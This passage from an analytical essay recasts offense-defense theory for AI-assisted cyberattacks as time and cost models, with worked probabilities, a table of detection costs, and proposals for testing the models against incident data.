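e^(−T/R)

If the attacker needs 40 hours and the defender takes 24 on average, the attacker finishes first 19 percent of the time. If AI cuts the attacker's time to four hours, the chance rises to 85 percent. If AI also makes the defender ten times faster, the chance falls back to 19 percent. An equal speedup for both sides therefore favors neither, which is why the original mobility criterion was wrong about railways.

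The translated firepower criterion works more like a toll. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, each step costs the attacker $1,000 of work, and detection at any step costs the attacker $20,000 in lost tools and access:

| Chance of detection at each step | Attacker's loss if detected | Chance of completing all five steps | Average cost per successful intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | 59% | about $21,000 |
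| 30% | $20,000 | 17% | about $115,000 |
| 30% | $2,000 | 17% | about $26,000 |

Better detection makes each successful attack more than five times as expensive, but most of that increase disappears if AI lets the attacker replace the lost tools for a tenth of the price. Searching for flaws can therefore raise the attacker's cost, when defenders repair flaws that attackers were relying on, or lower it, when attackers find replacements more cheaply.

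Patch writing is defensive by both proposed criteria, because it shortens the defender's response time and removes flaws that attackers could use. Mobility and firepower could not produce this result. The exception is owners who install patches slowly, as in the PaperCut case. Flaw-finding favors defenders where the software's maker searches thoroughly and updates reach users within hours, and it favors attackers where repairs take months. These answers are definite only for a particular kind of owner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes a similar point about countries, some of which face attackers equipped with AI but cannot absorb AI defenses.

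The translated pair also yields testable predictions. AI should speed up single-step attacks more than attacks that need many steps, and it should speed up operations like Stuxnet least. Lohn's example of a single-step attack is Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read private information directly from web servers. The PaperCut campaign, in which break-ins far outnumbered full takeovers, is only weak evidence for the prediction, because in many of the networks the attacker did not attempt a takeover.

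Deliberate delays should help defenders as well. A system can lock an account after several wrong passwords or hold a very large file transfer until a person approves it. These measures slow an intruder without slowing the defender's response, much as barbed wire slowed infantry under fire. They also inconvenience employees, so organizations that value speed may not want them.

The new rules are harder to apply than the old ones, which were supposed to let an analyst judge a weapon by looking only at the weapon itself. The new rules require the analyst to know how fast a particular owner responds and how many layers an intruder must cross. The two new rules also overlap, because a delay gives the defender more time and uses up more of the attacker's resources.

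Comparing speeds also ignores the number of attacks, a problem Lohn raises too. If attacker and defender both become ten times faster, each attempt still succeeds 19 percent of the time, but the attacker can make ten times as many attempts in a month, so an analyst would have to count attempts separately.

Finally, stealing a company's data is far from winning a war. Huntley and Shives cite Gray's argument that a country able to absorb damage and fight on can tolerate some successful cyberattacks, as Britain endured bombing in the Second World War. The translated pair of criteria can help predict break-ins, but it cannot explain why states go to war, which the original theory was meant to do.

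### Incident data

Researchers have tested parts of these proposals against real events. Vaynman and Volpe used the record of arms control negotiations, which provides evidence about treaties but not about whether attackers or defenders win in a network. Malone's cost ratios for the Estonia and Stuxnet cyberattacks depended heavily on which expenses he counted. Lohn notes that he and his colleagues once found estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million. Huntley and Shives call for a precise empirical method and warn that secrecy makes the necessary cost data hard to get.

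One advantage of the translated mobility criterion is that times are easier to observe than costs. Mandiant's figure for the time from patch to exploitation measures part of the time attackers take, but it mixes zero-days with n-days. GreyNoise's timeline of the PaperCut campaign is much more detailed, but it does not show how long each victim took to notice the intruder. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports rarely allow confident conclusions about AI's role, since a rise in recorded attacks may come from better detection.

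A proper test would compare owners who run similar software but install patches at different speeds. If AI mainly helps attackers build exploits from patches faster, break-ins through n-days should rise most among owners who take weeks to install patches and hardly at all among those whose software updates within hours. If break-ins rose equally in both groups, after adjusting for how often each group is targeted and how well it detects break-ins, the translated mobility criterion would be wrong.
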